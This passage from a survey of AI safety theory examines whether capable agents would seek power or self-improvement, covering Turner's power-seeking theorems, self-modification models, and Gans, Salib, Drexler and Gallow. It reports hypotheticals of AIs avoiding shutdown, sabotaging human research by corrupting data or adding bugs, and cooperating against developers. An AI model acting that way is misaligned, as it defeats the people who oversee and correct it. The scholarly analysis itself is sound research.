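They used the *Markov decision process*, the standard model in reinforcement learning. An agent moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward for the state it is in. The chance of reaching each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the highest total reward, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1.

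Turner and his co-authors defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measured it by

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where V*(s, γ) is the value of the best policy starting from state s, R(s) is the reward in s itself, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot affect the reward it already has. The factor in front turns a total into an average per step.

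Suppose the reward in each state is an independent random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever and gets the same reward R each time. V* is then R/(1 − γ), which the subtraction and scaling reduce to R. The average of R is 1/2, so the POWER of the shutdown state is 1/2. If the agent can instead choose which of two states to stay in, it takes the one with the higher reward. The larger of two such random numbers averages 2/3, so the POWER of the state where it makes this choice is 2/3.

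Moving to a state with more POWER is not always the best choice. In one small world that Turner and colleagues constructed, the agent's first step can lead to a state with a POWER of 3/4 or to one with a POWER of 2/3, yet the second is better for two thirds of reward functions. Going through a state with more options can delay an agent that already has a specific goal.

### What "most" means

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrated the counting argument with a simple example from the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. Any three different rewards, such as 10, 5 and 0, can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways.

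| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Going right is best in four of the six. The same proportion holds if the rewards are independent random numbers from one distribution. Each outcome then has the same chance of being the best, so the best outcome is on the two-outcome branch two times out of three. If that branch had three outcomes, the proportion would be three out of four.

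The general proof swaps rewards between outcomes. If a reward function makes going left best, then exchanging the rewards of the ghost and the cherry makes going right best. Each arrangement of rewards that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, and no two share a partner, so the arrangements favouring left can never outnumber those favouring right. In the 2021 theorems, an action is best for "most" reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the action as favour the alternative.

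This claim is weaker than it sounds, because "most" here means at least half, and the count gives every rearrangement equal weight, even those a designer would be unlikely to choose. Turner and colleagues pointed this out themselves and noted that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

The swap also works only if the world has a certain symmetry: the futures that the agent can reach by one action must include a relabelled copy of those it can reach by the other. Few complicated worlds meet this condition exactly. A looser condition is enough for agents that care only about their long-run average reward, because only the states where they could end up matter. Shutdown is one such state and there are usually many others, so most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.

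At the other extreme, an agent that cares only about its next reward has no reason to keep its options open. If rewards are independent and random, a first step that leads to a hundred outcomes is no more likely to be the agent's best choice than a first step that leads to only one. The value of keeping options open therefore depends on a long future, as the value of self-improvement did in Omohundro's argument.

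### Agents that choose imperfectly

The 2021 theorems apply only to optimal policies, which real AI systems rarely have. Turner and Tadepalli extended the counting argument to any decision procedure that is *retargetable*. Such a procedure takes some setting as input, often a reward function, and produces an outcome in one of two sets, A or B. It is retargetable from A to B if, whenever a setting makes A more likely, some rearrangement of that setting makes B more likely. If n rearrangements do this without ever producing the same setting twice, at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. In the Pac-Man example n is 2, which matches the count of four to two.

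The procedure can be simple. Turner and Tadepalli's examples include a program that reads a number from 1 to 6 and runs into the ghost only if the number is 1, and another that picks an outcome at random. A program that always runs into the ghost isn't retargetable. The theorem assumes little about motives. The random program usually survives, because two of the three outcomes involve surviving, but it isn't trying to survive and would have no reason to improve itself.

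Turner and Tadepalli's larger example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game that was long very difficult for AI systems. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, could not train an agent to leave the first room, so changing the rewards could not get the agent to go elsewhere. Suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms, one of which contains a sword. If its agent stays in the first room, it must value the key there more than the sword, so swapping the two values would make it go to the sword instead. They suggested that more impressive algorithms are generally more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced training would therefore tend to produce agents that seek power.

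In that argument, greater ability leads to power-seeking. The claim that an agent will pursue greater ability requires a reason for it to do so, and the theorem does not provide one. An agent that cannot leave the first room might do much better if it could explore, but nothing in the model allows it to notice this or act on it.

Turner also became more careful about what reward functions represent. In their 2022 paper, he and Tadepalli warned that rewards shape a network during training but don't ensure that the trained system will pursue reward in new situations. Counting reward functions is therefore different from counting the goals that trained systems will have. They described the idea that different rewards would produce different internal goals as speculation. They also wrote that their results would not be concerning if an AI's goals matched people's interests, and would not apply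 if its decisions were not retargetable.

### Thorstad's objections to the theorems

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepted the mathematics of the 2021 paper but denied that it shows AI systems would try to disempower humanity. Most of the theorems concern shutdown and keeping options open. The claim that agents would gather resources to everyone else's detriment is only a conjecture in the paper. Thorstad also pointed out that POWER measures an agent's ability to achieve its goals, which is as useful for saving whales as for taking over the world.

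This point does little to weaken the claim that better cognition is useful, which can be true even if no one else loses. Two of Thorstad's other points are more fundamental because they challenge the method of counting.

In one thought experiment, designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states. The agent can move freely within Dreamland, but it can never leave or do anything except count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that going there is best for most reward functions. If AI systems would go there, the danger is easy to avoid. If they would instead stay away because they see that Dreamland is much the same as being shut down, then the number of states is a poor guide to their behaviour.

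A partial answer is to count only differences that the agent could care about. Turner and Tadepalli did this in part of their analysis of *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the reward depends only on the items the player is carrying. Splitting a room into a thousand near-identical states then adds no new options, and Dreamland would count as a single outcome. But the result then depends on which differences matter to a particular AI, which can't be determined from the theorems.

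Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Someone who values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could not easily have had those values swapped. Adding more crimes to the person's options would increase the number of rearrangements that favour crime without making the person more likely to commit one. Similarly, an AI that learned its values from reasonable training might be very unlikely to end up with most of the possible rearrangements.

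Turner and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They presented their count as what to expect of an arbitrary reward function when nothing else is known about it, and added that even well-meaning designers may find it hard to specify one without bad incentives. Thorstad's objection is strongest when people know a lot about how an AI got its goals. He separately criticized the informal arguments for power-seeking, and drew on a different model by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow.

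### What better thinking is worth to a perfect agent

The agents in the region model and in the main theorems of 2021 already choose optimally, so they would gain nothing from better thinking, like the ideal agent in Good's theorem. They also know how their world works, what state it is in and what they want, so they have no use for more information. These theorems alone therefore can't show that cognitive enhancement is a convergent instrumental goal.

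Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggested a way to treat computing power as a resource in their model: the agent can normally act only once every hundred turns, but can act more often if it acquires certain resources. They called such solutions "somewhat ad hoc". The extra computing power would not improve the agent's individual choices. Since only the final state counts, acting more often would help only if there were a deadline or the world changed between turns. They thought that a model of limited agents might reveal reasons to acquire computing power, work out difficult logical truths and become more rational, but they did not build one.

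*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) came closer to modelling self-improvement directly. At each step, the agent in this model chooses an action in the world and also the policy it will use at the next step, which can be its present policy or a new one. In a second version, it chooses its next utility function instead of its next policy. Which policy or utility function it chooses depends on how it evaluates the future.

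| Type of agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Whether it expects a changed policy to change its actions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Not necessarily | Gives itself a utility function that scores everything at the maximum |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | No | Doesn't care whether it modifies itself, and may do itself damage |
| Realistic | The one it has now | Yes | Makes only changes that do no harm by its present standard |

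Everitt and his co-authors illustrated the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. A hedonistic agent would use the command. A realistic agent would foresee that using it would make its later self stop caring about winning, so it would leave its utility function alone.

Everitt and colleagues' main theorem is that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are exactly as good, judged by its original utility function. They presented this as a safety result, since such an agent never rewrites itself to its own harm. But it never benefits from rewriting itself either, because its first policy was already optimal. They remarked that some rewrites might save computing time, as in the Gödel machine, but computation takes no time in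 their model, so the agent would gain nothing from the saving.

### Putting a value on better thinking

Better choices can have value only in a model where the agent can choose imperfectly. Turner and colleagues sketched such a case in an appendix. They observed that some policy would let anyone pick the winning lottery ticket, but that it would be odd to say everyone therefore has the power to win. They suggested measuring POWER by the best policy the agent knows about.

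In their example, an agent can finish in any of five states. At first it knows nothing and acts at random, so its POWER is the average of a single random reward. Once it knows how to reach three of the states, its POWER is the average of the best of three rewards, and once it can reach all five, the average of the best of five. If rewards are distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, these averages are 0.5, 0.75 and about 0.83. The agent has gained POWER by learning, without moving or acquiring anything.

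An agent's knowledge also affects which position is more useful to it. Going left leads to two final states that are easy to reach. Going right leads to one that is easy to reach and two that each require one particular action out of an astronomical number. An agent that hasn't discovered those two actions has more POWER on the left, while an agent with perfect knowledge has more on the right.

A similar calculation, which does not come from any of these papers, puts a value on thinking itself. Suppose that an agent can compare k plans before each decision. The values of the plans are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the agent judges them accurately and picks the best. The chance that all k plans are worth less than x is xᵏ, so the value that it can expect is

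∫₀¹ (1 − xᵏ) dx = k/(k + 1)

This is 0.5 for one plan, 0.75 for three and 0.9 for nine. It is also the chance that the agent's chosen plan is better than a new plan picked at random.

In this model, the benefit of having more options depends on how many the agent can compare, and vice versa. An agent that has nine plans but can compare only three expects 0.75, as does an agent that can compare nine but has only three. The first would gain only from a better mind, and the second only from more options.

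This calculation averages over the agent's uncertainty about its own plans, not over the goals it might have had, so Thorstad's objection about rearranged values does not apply. Even if an agent has one fixed goal and could not easily have had another, it does better by comparing nine plans than three.

The calculation supports the usefulness claim, but whether the agent should improve itself still depends on how many decisions it has left. Suppose that each time the agent triples the number of plans it can compare, the work takes up the time of 10 decisions, and it gets no value from them. The break-even rule for the chess program's rewrite then gives how many decisions must remain for the change to be worthwhile.

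| Change in the number of plans compared | Expected value of each decision | Decisions the agent must have left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Rises from 0.50 to 0.75 | More than 30 |
| 3 to 9 | Rises from 0.75 to 0.90 | More than 60 |
| 9 to 27 | Rises from 0.90 to 0.96 | More than 150 |
| 27 to 81 | Rises from 0.96 to 0.99 | More than 420 |

The gains would be smaller if the plans were similar, because comparing nine copies of the same plan is no better than considering it once. The gains would also be smaller if the agent judged plans badly. An agent that chose at random would average 0.5 however many plans it compared.

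Poor judgment is also what makes self-modification dangerous. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, took the model of Everitt and colleagues and allowed the agent to make choices that fall short of the best by up to a small amount ε. They found that the resulting loss can grow exponentially. After t steps, it can be as large as roughly

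min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

where the second term is all the value that the agent could ever obtain from that point on. With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.01, the possible loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 1 by step 45 and the full 10 by step 67.

The cause is discounting. At this rate, the agent gives harm that begins 44 steps from now about 1% of the weight it will give that harm when it begins. A rewrite that will lose the agent 1 unit of utility, as valued at that point, therefore looks like an error of 0.01 today, which is small enough for the agent to make by mistake. Tětek and his co-authors found no such growth when the agent chooses perfectly but has slightly wrong information. For example, if it misjudges the utility of each step by up to 0.01, it loses at most about 0.2, however long it runs. These are worst cases for an agent that can rewrite itself completely at every step and that nobody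 corrects.

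## Arguments that a capable agent might not improve itself, 2017 to 2026

An agent that understood the risks of rewriting itself might decide not to try. The economist Joshua Gans and the law professor Peter Salib both argue this, because they think an AI would have as much trouble controlling a more capable AI as people would. The engineer Eric Drexler argues instead that AI could improve very quickly without any AI wanting to improve itself. All three accept that better cognition is useful but doubt that a capable system would necessarily seek it.

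### Gans's paperclip maker

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans 2018), first circulated in 2017, starts from Bostrom's story of an AI that takes over the world's resources to make paperclips. Gans asked whether such an AI would choose to acquire the power a takeover requires. He used an economic model called the jungle, in which agents do not trade and the strong can take whatever the weak have.

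People in the model have strengths s from 0 to 1, and a person of strength s holds f(s) units of resources. The AI starts with a strength of 0. It can raise its strength to y at a cost of c(y) and then take the resources of everyone weaker, so it chooses y to maximise

∫₀ʸ f(s) ds − c(y)

Suppose that people hold 100 units in total, spread evenly, and that reaching strength y uses up 40y units. The AI then gains 60y units on balance, so it raises y to 1 and takes everything. If reaching strength y uses up 100y² units instead, the AI stops at y = 1/2, because any further increase would use up more units than it brought in.

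Up to this point, the AI can simply buy strength. Gans then made two assumptions about how it would have to get it:

1. An AI can improve itself only by using other AIs with specialised goals.
2. Gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power.

Under these assumptions, the paperclip maker never switches on a specialist whose only goal is power. The specialist would soon be stronger than the paperclip maker and could take everything it had. It would spend those resources on gaining still more power, leaving none for paperclips. The paperclip maker can foresee this, and it would make at least some paperclips on its own.

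Gans's result concerns power rather than intelligence. His paperclip maker switches on research AIs, such as one that looks for ways to make paperclips from new materials, because it can withhold resources from them. Much of what Bostrom called cognitive enhancement would therefore still happen. Research and power may also be hard to separate, since an AI that studied chemistry or computer security to make more paperclips would learn a good deal about how to overpower people.

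Gans rejected the third premise of Omohundro's 2008 argument, that a system can change itself. In his model, a system can only create another agent. He defended this assumption by pointing to the advantages of specialisation, but even if specialists improve faster, a system might still be able to improve itself more slowly. Gans acknowledged that the takeover becomes possible again if an AI can rewrite itself and hold its later self to the original goal, but wrote that his paper could not settle whether an AI can do both. In theory, Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would.

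He also considered whether the paperclip maker could build a specialist whose goal was to supply it with resources. He argued that the specialist could never be certain its work was finished, so it would keep gathering power with resources that the paperclip maker would rather spend on paperclips. This shows that the specialist would be wasteful, but not that the paperclip maker would be better off without it. Suppose the paperclip maker can make 1,000 paperclips alone, while a specialist would gather enough resources for a million and keep 99% of them. The paperclip maker could still make 10,000 with the rest.

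### Salib's improved successor

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, thought Gans's assumptions were too strong and tried to argue without them. He accepted that an AI might improve itself in many ways, and that it might eventually learn to *align* an improved version, which means ensuring that the new version pursues the goals its creator wants. Until then, he argued, the AI should fear more capable systems for the same reasons people do.

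Even if an AI copies its objective into its successor, the two may end up competing. Salib imagined a paperclip maker, AI1, that gives its successor, AI2, a copy of the objective AI1 received from its programmers. If that objective rewards each system only for the paperclips it makes itself, the two will compete for metal, and AI2 will win because it is more capable.

AI1 could avoid this by making both systems share a single score, but it may not care about the score. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system learns to pursue something that accompanied reward during training but differs from what its designers meant to reward. AI1 might have earned its rewards by bending wire and come to value bending for its own sake. AI2, with the same score, might discover that casting paperclips in moulds is faster and come to value casting. AI2 would make more paperclips, but AI1 would regard it as a failure.

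Salib cited a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys, in a world where keys were always scarce. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it went on collecting keys it could not use, apparently because it had learned to value the keys themselves. If AI1's real goals are like this, it can't copy them into AI2, because they are spread across billions of numerical parameters that neither people nor AI1 can yet interpret.

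He applied the same reasoning to other ways of improving:

| What the AI does | How its present goals could suffer |
|---|---|
| Trains a new system on a copy of its objective | The new system competes with it for resources |
| Retrains itself on the same objective | It may come to value something else |
| Makes millions of exact copies of itself | Each copy may favour itself, and a large group may do things that none of its members wants |
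| Moves to much faster hardware | Salib considered the risk fairly low, though a much faster mind might develop new priorities |

Salib mainly disputes Omohundro's fourth premise, arguing that an improvement does not benefit an agent's goals for its whole future if the improved agent no longer has them. He also doubts that an AI could predict what its successor would want, as the second premise requires.

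### What Salib's conclusion requires

Salib compared the six orders in which an AI could acquire three abilities: understanding the risk of self-improvement, improving itself, and aligning what it creates. If it learns alignment before it would otherwise have paused, it has no reason to wait and improves itself without stopping. If it can improve itself before it understands the risk, it makes some progress and then pauses.

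He thought an AI would most likely become able to understand the risk first, then to improve itself, and then to align the result. To improve itself on purpose, an AI must already know that it has goals and that a more capable system might pursue them in unexpected ways, which is nearly all it needs to know to see the danger. Alignment should come last because there are many more ways to build a capable system than to build one that also has the right goals. People fit this pattern too, since most can understand the danger in *Terminator 2*, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment.

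Salib predicted that AI progress would level off at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs had their way. On the Lawfare podcast he was more cautious, saying only that where understanding comes first, the danger from repeated self-improvement is "somewhat lower" than in the standard story. The stronger prediction requires all of the following:

1. The AI has goals that it wants its future self or successor to serve.
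2. Before it can create a more capable version, it understands that this version might have different goals.
3. It cannot yet make sure that the new version will share its goals.
4. The improvements that it can make safely would not take it very far.
5. The possible gain from a risky improvement does not outweigh the possible loss.
6. It can stop people and other AIs from making such improvements anyway.

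Salib says little about how large the gain might be, but its size greatly affects how much risk an AI should accept. The chess program expects 500 wins with its present code and 588 after a rewrite. If a version with different goals would win nothing, the program should rewrite itself only if it is more than 85% sure that its goal will survive. A paperclip maker that expects to make a million paperclips by itself, but a billion through a successor with the same goal, should accept a chance as low as 0.1% that the successor will share its goal.

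Even the paperclip maker might do better to wait before improving itself. A year of research that raised the chance of a successful transfer from 10% to 50% would multiply the expected number of paperclips by five. An AI with an open-ended goal and no enemies could therefore pause for a long time, but it would only be postponing the improvement.

Omohundro had recognised the danger that a change could alter a system's goals, and concluded that systems would study themselves carefully before changing anything. Gans and Salib start from the same danger but expect study to reduce it much less. If no amount of study could bring the chess program's risk of a ruinous rewrite below about 15%, the program would leave its code alone, as Salib predicts.

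Omohundro differs more from Gans. In his 2008 talk, he suggested that a system that could not modify its own code might build "proxy agents" to do the computations for it. He presented this as a way around a barrier and did not mention that a proxy might act against the system that built it.

### Small changes and safe ones

Several readers of Salib's draft objected that many improvements do not require a successor. An AI could add processors, attach a calculator or a search engine, keep better notes, or replace an algorithm with one that it can prove gives the same answers in less time. Salib replied on the AI Alignment Forum that modifying oneself carries the same risk as building a successor. If the change altered the AI's goals, the altered version would want to keep the new ones and would refuse to change back.

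The AI can reduce this risk by trying each change on a copy it controls while the original keeps running. The test might still miss a change of goals that shows up only later, and small risks add up. If each of 100 changes has a 1% chance of altering the AI's goals, the chance that the goals stay the same through all 100 is about 37%. With a 0.1% risk for each change, it is about 90%.

Faster hardware is the hardest case for Salib's argument, because it need not change what the AI has learned. He called it a limited kind of improvement and suggested that people might notice an AI building a semiconductor factory. But an AI could rent computers instead of making them, and the benefit is not obviously limited, judging by Hall's figures for faster hardware.

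### An AI that solves its own alignment problem

An AI might also learn to pass on its goals sooner than Salib expected. It could run thousands of experiments on copies of itself, and it would not have to work out what people value. Salib argued that if alignment were easier than self-improvement, people would probably solve it soon too, since they can already improve AI. That argument is weaker if the AI can do research much faster than people.

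*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restates the classic claim that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, whatever they want. It allows that an AI may need to become smarter before it can understand and edit its own "mess of weights". Alternatively, the AI might work out how to build a more comprehensible AI that can understand itself. The new AI would be easier to check, but the old one would still have to transfer its goals out of a mind it could not read.

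If an AI puts off improving itself only until it can align its successor with its own goals, people get only a delay. Salib hoped that humans would use the time to solve alignment first. But an AI might become dangerous before it could safely improve itself, as happens in the main scenario of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

### Competition between AIs and between developers

Salib accepted that rivalry could lead to improvements that no individual AI wanted, just as it pushes human developers to build systems they consider dangerous. But he thought AIs might cooperate better than people do, because they could show each other their code, exact copies could predict each other's choices, and the first systems able to improve themselves would be few. These systems might even obstruct human research by corrupting data or adding bugs to code. As Salib noted, however, showing code to a rival helps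 only if the rival can understand it, and the AIs in his argument cannot understand even their own goals.

He also observed that people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones, and treated this as a further reason for AIs to hold back human progress. But the prospect of being replaced could just as well make an AI reckless. A paperclip maker that expects its owners to delete it next month has almost nothing to lose by building a successor, even one with only a small chance of sharing its goal. AIs that do not care whether their goals survive have no reason to wait, and if such systems exist, they could overtake the cautious ones.

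Developers can train a more capable system whether or not the current one approves, and they already use AI in their own research. Salib conceded that by doing so, people could waste the opportunity created by AIs' reluctance to improve themselves. He also said that people could use systems with no grasp of their own goals as tools to improve AI, which he called a serious danger but left outside the scope of his argument.

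### Drexler on improvement without an agent

Drexler had centred his account on such tools in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a book-length report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. AI research consists of many separate tasks, including designing training methods, building benchmarks, searching for better network architectures and designing chips. If AI can eventually speed up every human task, it can speed up each of these, and the results will make the next round of research faster. This would be a version of Good's intelligence explosion, but no single system would have to redesign itself or want to become smarter.

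Drexler illustrated the idea with machine translation. A translation program may need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and human psychology, but its task is only to translate the text it is given. Other systems develop and test the next version, and they can learn from the experience of every copy in use. He called the general model *comprehensive AI services* because it includes the service of developing new services when people ask for them.

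Drexler argued from Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis that most such systems would not have goals about the future, and so would not satisfy Omohundro's first premise. If any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, a very intelligent system can have a goal that covers one sentence and ends in a second. Like a chess program with one game left, it would gain nothing from a long project of self-improvement. Drexler added that developers who reward speed and efficiency would tend to train such projects out of it.

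A task needs limits on time and resources, not just a narrow subject, to be safe in this way. Drexler recalled the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's remark that a system trying to play the best possible game of chess could have a reason to turn everything within reach into chess-playing machinery.

He still expected AI systems as a whole to keep getting smarter because companies and governments compete, much as an economy grows without a plan. He called this a *tropism*, the biologists' word for a tendency like a plant's growth towards light. Organisations that use AI services might also deliberately pursue Bostrom's instrumental goals. On this account, better cognition is as useful as Bostrom thought, but the motive to seek it can belong to the people who direct the research.

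The main weakness in Drexler's argument is his claim that self-improving agents would offer little that services could not. An investor might want a system that makes money for years, by whatever means it can find, with hardly any supervision. Services could do each part of the work, but someone would have to keep deciding what to ask for, and an agent that made those decisions would save time. Drexler expected scientific curiosity and long-standing ambitions to encourage people to build general agents, and thought they would probably succeed unless someone actively prevented it. He hoped that by then people would have powerful AI services to help control such agents.

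In *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler judged that his abstract model fitted the development of AI quite well, although he had not anticipated the forms that language models took. He also stressed that he had meant to add to existing concerns about agents, not dismiss them. In his model, dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge "with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably".

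Any agent that did emerge could use the same research services to improve itself. The chess program needed more than 120 games left to play to justify a rewrite that took the time of 20 games. If ordering the new algorithm from a development service took the time of only 2 games, the program would need just over 12.

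## Philosophers' tests of the step from useful to pursued, 2019 to 2026

Gans and Salib each gave a reason why an AI might choose not to improve its own mind. Several philosophers have asked more generally how likely an agent is to pursue a better mind if having one would help it reach its goals. Most of Bostrom's later critics accept that better cognition is useful but doubt that we can infer much from this about what an agent will do.

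### Häggström's four difficulties

In 2019 the mathematician Olle Häggström examined the orthogonality and convergence theses together in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*. He considered this framework the only one available for predicting what a future AI would want, but aimed to show that it was still tentative and needed more scrutiny. He went through four difficulties with it in *Häggström on AI Motivations and Risk* (2019), an interview on the podcast Philosophical Disquisitions.

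One kind of counterexample involves final goals that refer to the agent itself. Bostrom had mentioned a superintelligent AI whose final goal is to be stupid, and such an agent would use its intelligence to make itself stupid. Goals like this are easy to invent, but engineers have little reason to build agents that have them, so they do not undermine a claim about "many" agents.

Incoherent goals are a harder case. Suppose an AI's goal is to write down the largest prime number. There is no largest prime, and a cleverer AI would discover this sooner. Until then, it has a reason to improve its mathematics. Afterwards, the goal gives it no guidance, so nobody can predict what it will do by asking what would help it achieve that goal.

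Häggström also asked whether moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks, would undermine the orthogonality thesis. If there are moral facts, and if understanding them changes what an agent wants, an AI that made itself smarter to serve its goal could lose that goal as a result. An AI that foresaw this would have the same reason as Salib's AI not to improve itself. Philosophers dispute both conditions.

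The remaining difficulty is that training may not keep instrumental and final goals separate, as in the experiment where an AI kept collecting keys it could not use. Omohundro and Bostrom assumed that an agent wants better cognition only as a means. But an AI whose developers rewarded it for learning might come to value learning for its own sake. It would then seek knowledge that did nothing for its other goals, and Bostrom's exception for useless knowledge would not apply to it. The pursuit claim would be true of this AI, but not for the reason Omohundro and Bostrom gave.

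Häggström, writing with Miller and Yampolskiy in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), still called Omohundro and Bostrom's framework the "best and pretty much only game in town". They expected almost any somewhat irrational AI to want to become rational. The exceptions were an AI that others would treat worse if they knew it was rational, and an AI whose final goal was partly to be irrational.

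Their paper opens with a story about a paperclip-making AI that is less intelligent than a human. It makes itself smarter so that it can make more paperclips. On reaching human level, it realises that its programmers will probably turn it off, and that they would not believe a promise to look after them. It therefore rewrites its goal to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips, and later makes its code easier to read so that they can check the change. It no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips by the time it is able to.

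In this story, the drive to self-improvement works as Omohundro predicted, but the improved mind serves different goals. Miller and colleagues thought that how much the goals change depends on the power of others around the AI. An AI far more powerful than everyone else can keep its original goal. If a few others are strong enough to matter, it will probably make some changes, and among many equally capable rivals it might have to give up almost all of its original goal. The changes help only if others can at least partly see the AI's goals, the same condition that made ignorance useful in Bostrom's strategic cases.

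### Müller and Cannon on two kinds of intelligence

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Müller and Cannon argued that the usual case for existential risk from AI relies on an ambiguous word. They reduced the case to two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal (the orthogonality thesis).

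"Intelligence" in the premise about control means general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities and more. In the orthogonality thesis, it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to a given end. Müller and Cannon thought that each premise was true in its own sense of the word, but that the argument was then invalid. If the word has the same sense in both premises, they argued, one of them is false.

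Müller and Cannon tested this on Omohundro's chess machine. A chess program may play better than any human with no information about anything beyond an eight-by-eight board. To decide that it needs more computing power, it has to stop comparing moves and consider its own situation. They called this a change of frame, and compared it to the difference between a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

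Müller and Cannon then imagined AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of the program that beat the best human Go players. On the usual story, it can realise that it will not win if somebody turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose, but apparently not that some things matter more than winning at Go. They saw no reason why a system able to think so widely would stop there. People sometimes reflect on their goals and change them, so a machine with greater general intelligence should be able to do so too.

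The point about frames supports an earlier doubt about Omohundro's third premise, that a system counts changing itself among its options. The point about reflection is weaker. AlphaGo+++ could ask whether anything matters more than winning and answer no, because it would judge the question by the goal it already had. It might also understand why people think robbery is wrong without caring. Müller and Cannon said this second reply needs its own defence, since some philosophers hold that nobody can really know an action is right without being at least somewhat moved to do it.

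Even if Müller and Cannon are right, the motive for self-improvement largely remains. Someone who is unsure what to do with her life has a good reason to learn more before deciding. A machine that reflected on its goals would have the same reason to want better judgment, at least until it had settled on them. Müller and Cannon therefore challenge the idea that a superintelligence might be content to make paperclips much more than the idea that it would want to think better.

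### Gallow's agent with random desires

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested Bostrom's inference more precisely in "Instrumental Divergence", which appeared in 2024 after circulating as a draft. He imagined Sia, a superintelligent and perfectly rational agent whose desires we know nothing about, and considered the usefulness claim and the pursuit claim separately.

Gallow remarked that being a billionaire might help him, but that he was not at all likely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. Some people had told him that such things would have low costs for a superintelligence. He answered that a cost is just something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says Sia's costs are low is already making a claim about her desires. That is only partly right, because if an upgrade takes Sia a second and would take a person a year, she gives up less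 of whatever else she might have done with the time.

It is easy to think of desires that give Sia no reason to improve herself. If all she wants is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, an upgrade would only keep you waiting. Bostrom's claim is about what is likely, however, so Gallow needed probabilities. He set up the problem as follows:

1. List every way the world could be. Each "world" is a complete history, which includes what Sia does.
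2. Represent Sia's desires by a number D(w) for each world w, with higher numbers for worlds that satisfy her more.
3. Draw these numbers at random. Every world has the same average value, a number is as likely to fall a given distance above the average as below it, and the value of one world gives no information about the value of any other.
4. Give Sia a decision, and work out how likely each option is to have the highest expected utility.

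Take a one-off choice between two options, A and B. Let P_A(w) be the probability of world w if Sia chooses A, and P_B(w) its probability if she chooses B. The difference in expected utility is

EU(A) − EU(B) = Σ [P_A(w) − P_B(w)] · D(w)

Each set of probabilities adds up to 1, so the differences in brackets add up to 0 and the average value of D cancels out. This leaves a sum of independent terms, each equally likely to be above or below zero by any given amount. Sia is therefore exactly as likely to prefer A to B as B to A, whatever the options are, including when A is upgrading her mind and B is leaving it alone.

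With three or more options, one of them can be more likely than the others to come out best. Suppose the numbers follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation σ. Our uncertainty about how much Sia values option A then has a standard deviation of

σ · √(Σ P_A(w)²)

An option with one certain outcome has the full spread σ. An option with four equally likely outcomes has half that spread, because good and bad outcomes partly cancel. The option with the widest spread is the most likely to rank last, but also the most likely to rank first. Sia is therefore somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance, which is the first bias that Gallow found.

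He thought it might count slightly against cognitive enhancement, since Sia cannot know what a cleverer Sia would choose. Suppose that leaving her mind alone has one certain outcome, while each of two upgrades has four equally likely outcomes, all of them different. Leaving her mind alone is then the best option with a probability of about 40%, and each upgrade with a probability of about 30%. But this means Sia would upgrade her mind in one way or the other about 60% of the time. With more kinds of upgrade, the total would be higher, and the model does not determine how many kinds there are.

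### Decisions in several stages

Gallow then considered decisions in which one choice leads to another, for two kinds of agent. A *resolute* agent settles on a complete plan at the start and sticks to it. A *sophisticated* agent expects her later self to decide again, and takes that into account when choosing now.

Suppose Sia can have one of ten prizes. Each day she either takes that day's prize, which ends the game, or waits. If she reaches the tenth day, she must take the last prize. A resolute Sia chooses among ten plans, and only one of them takes the first prize. If all ten are equally likely to be best, she waits on the first day nine times out of ten. A sophisticated Sia also waits nine times out of ten, because she compares the first prize with the best of the other nine. Gallow concluded that Sia would be biased towards choices that leave her more choices later.

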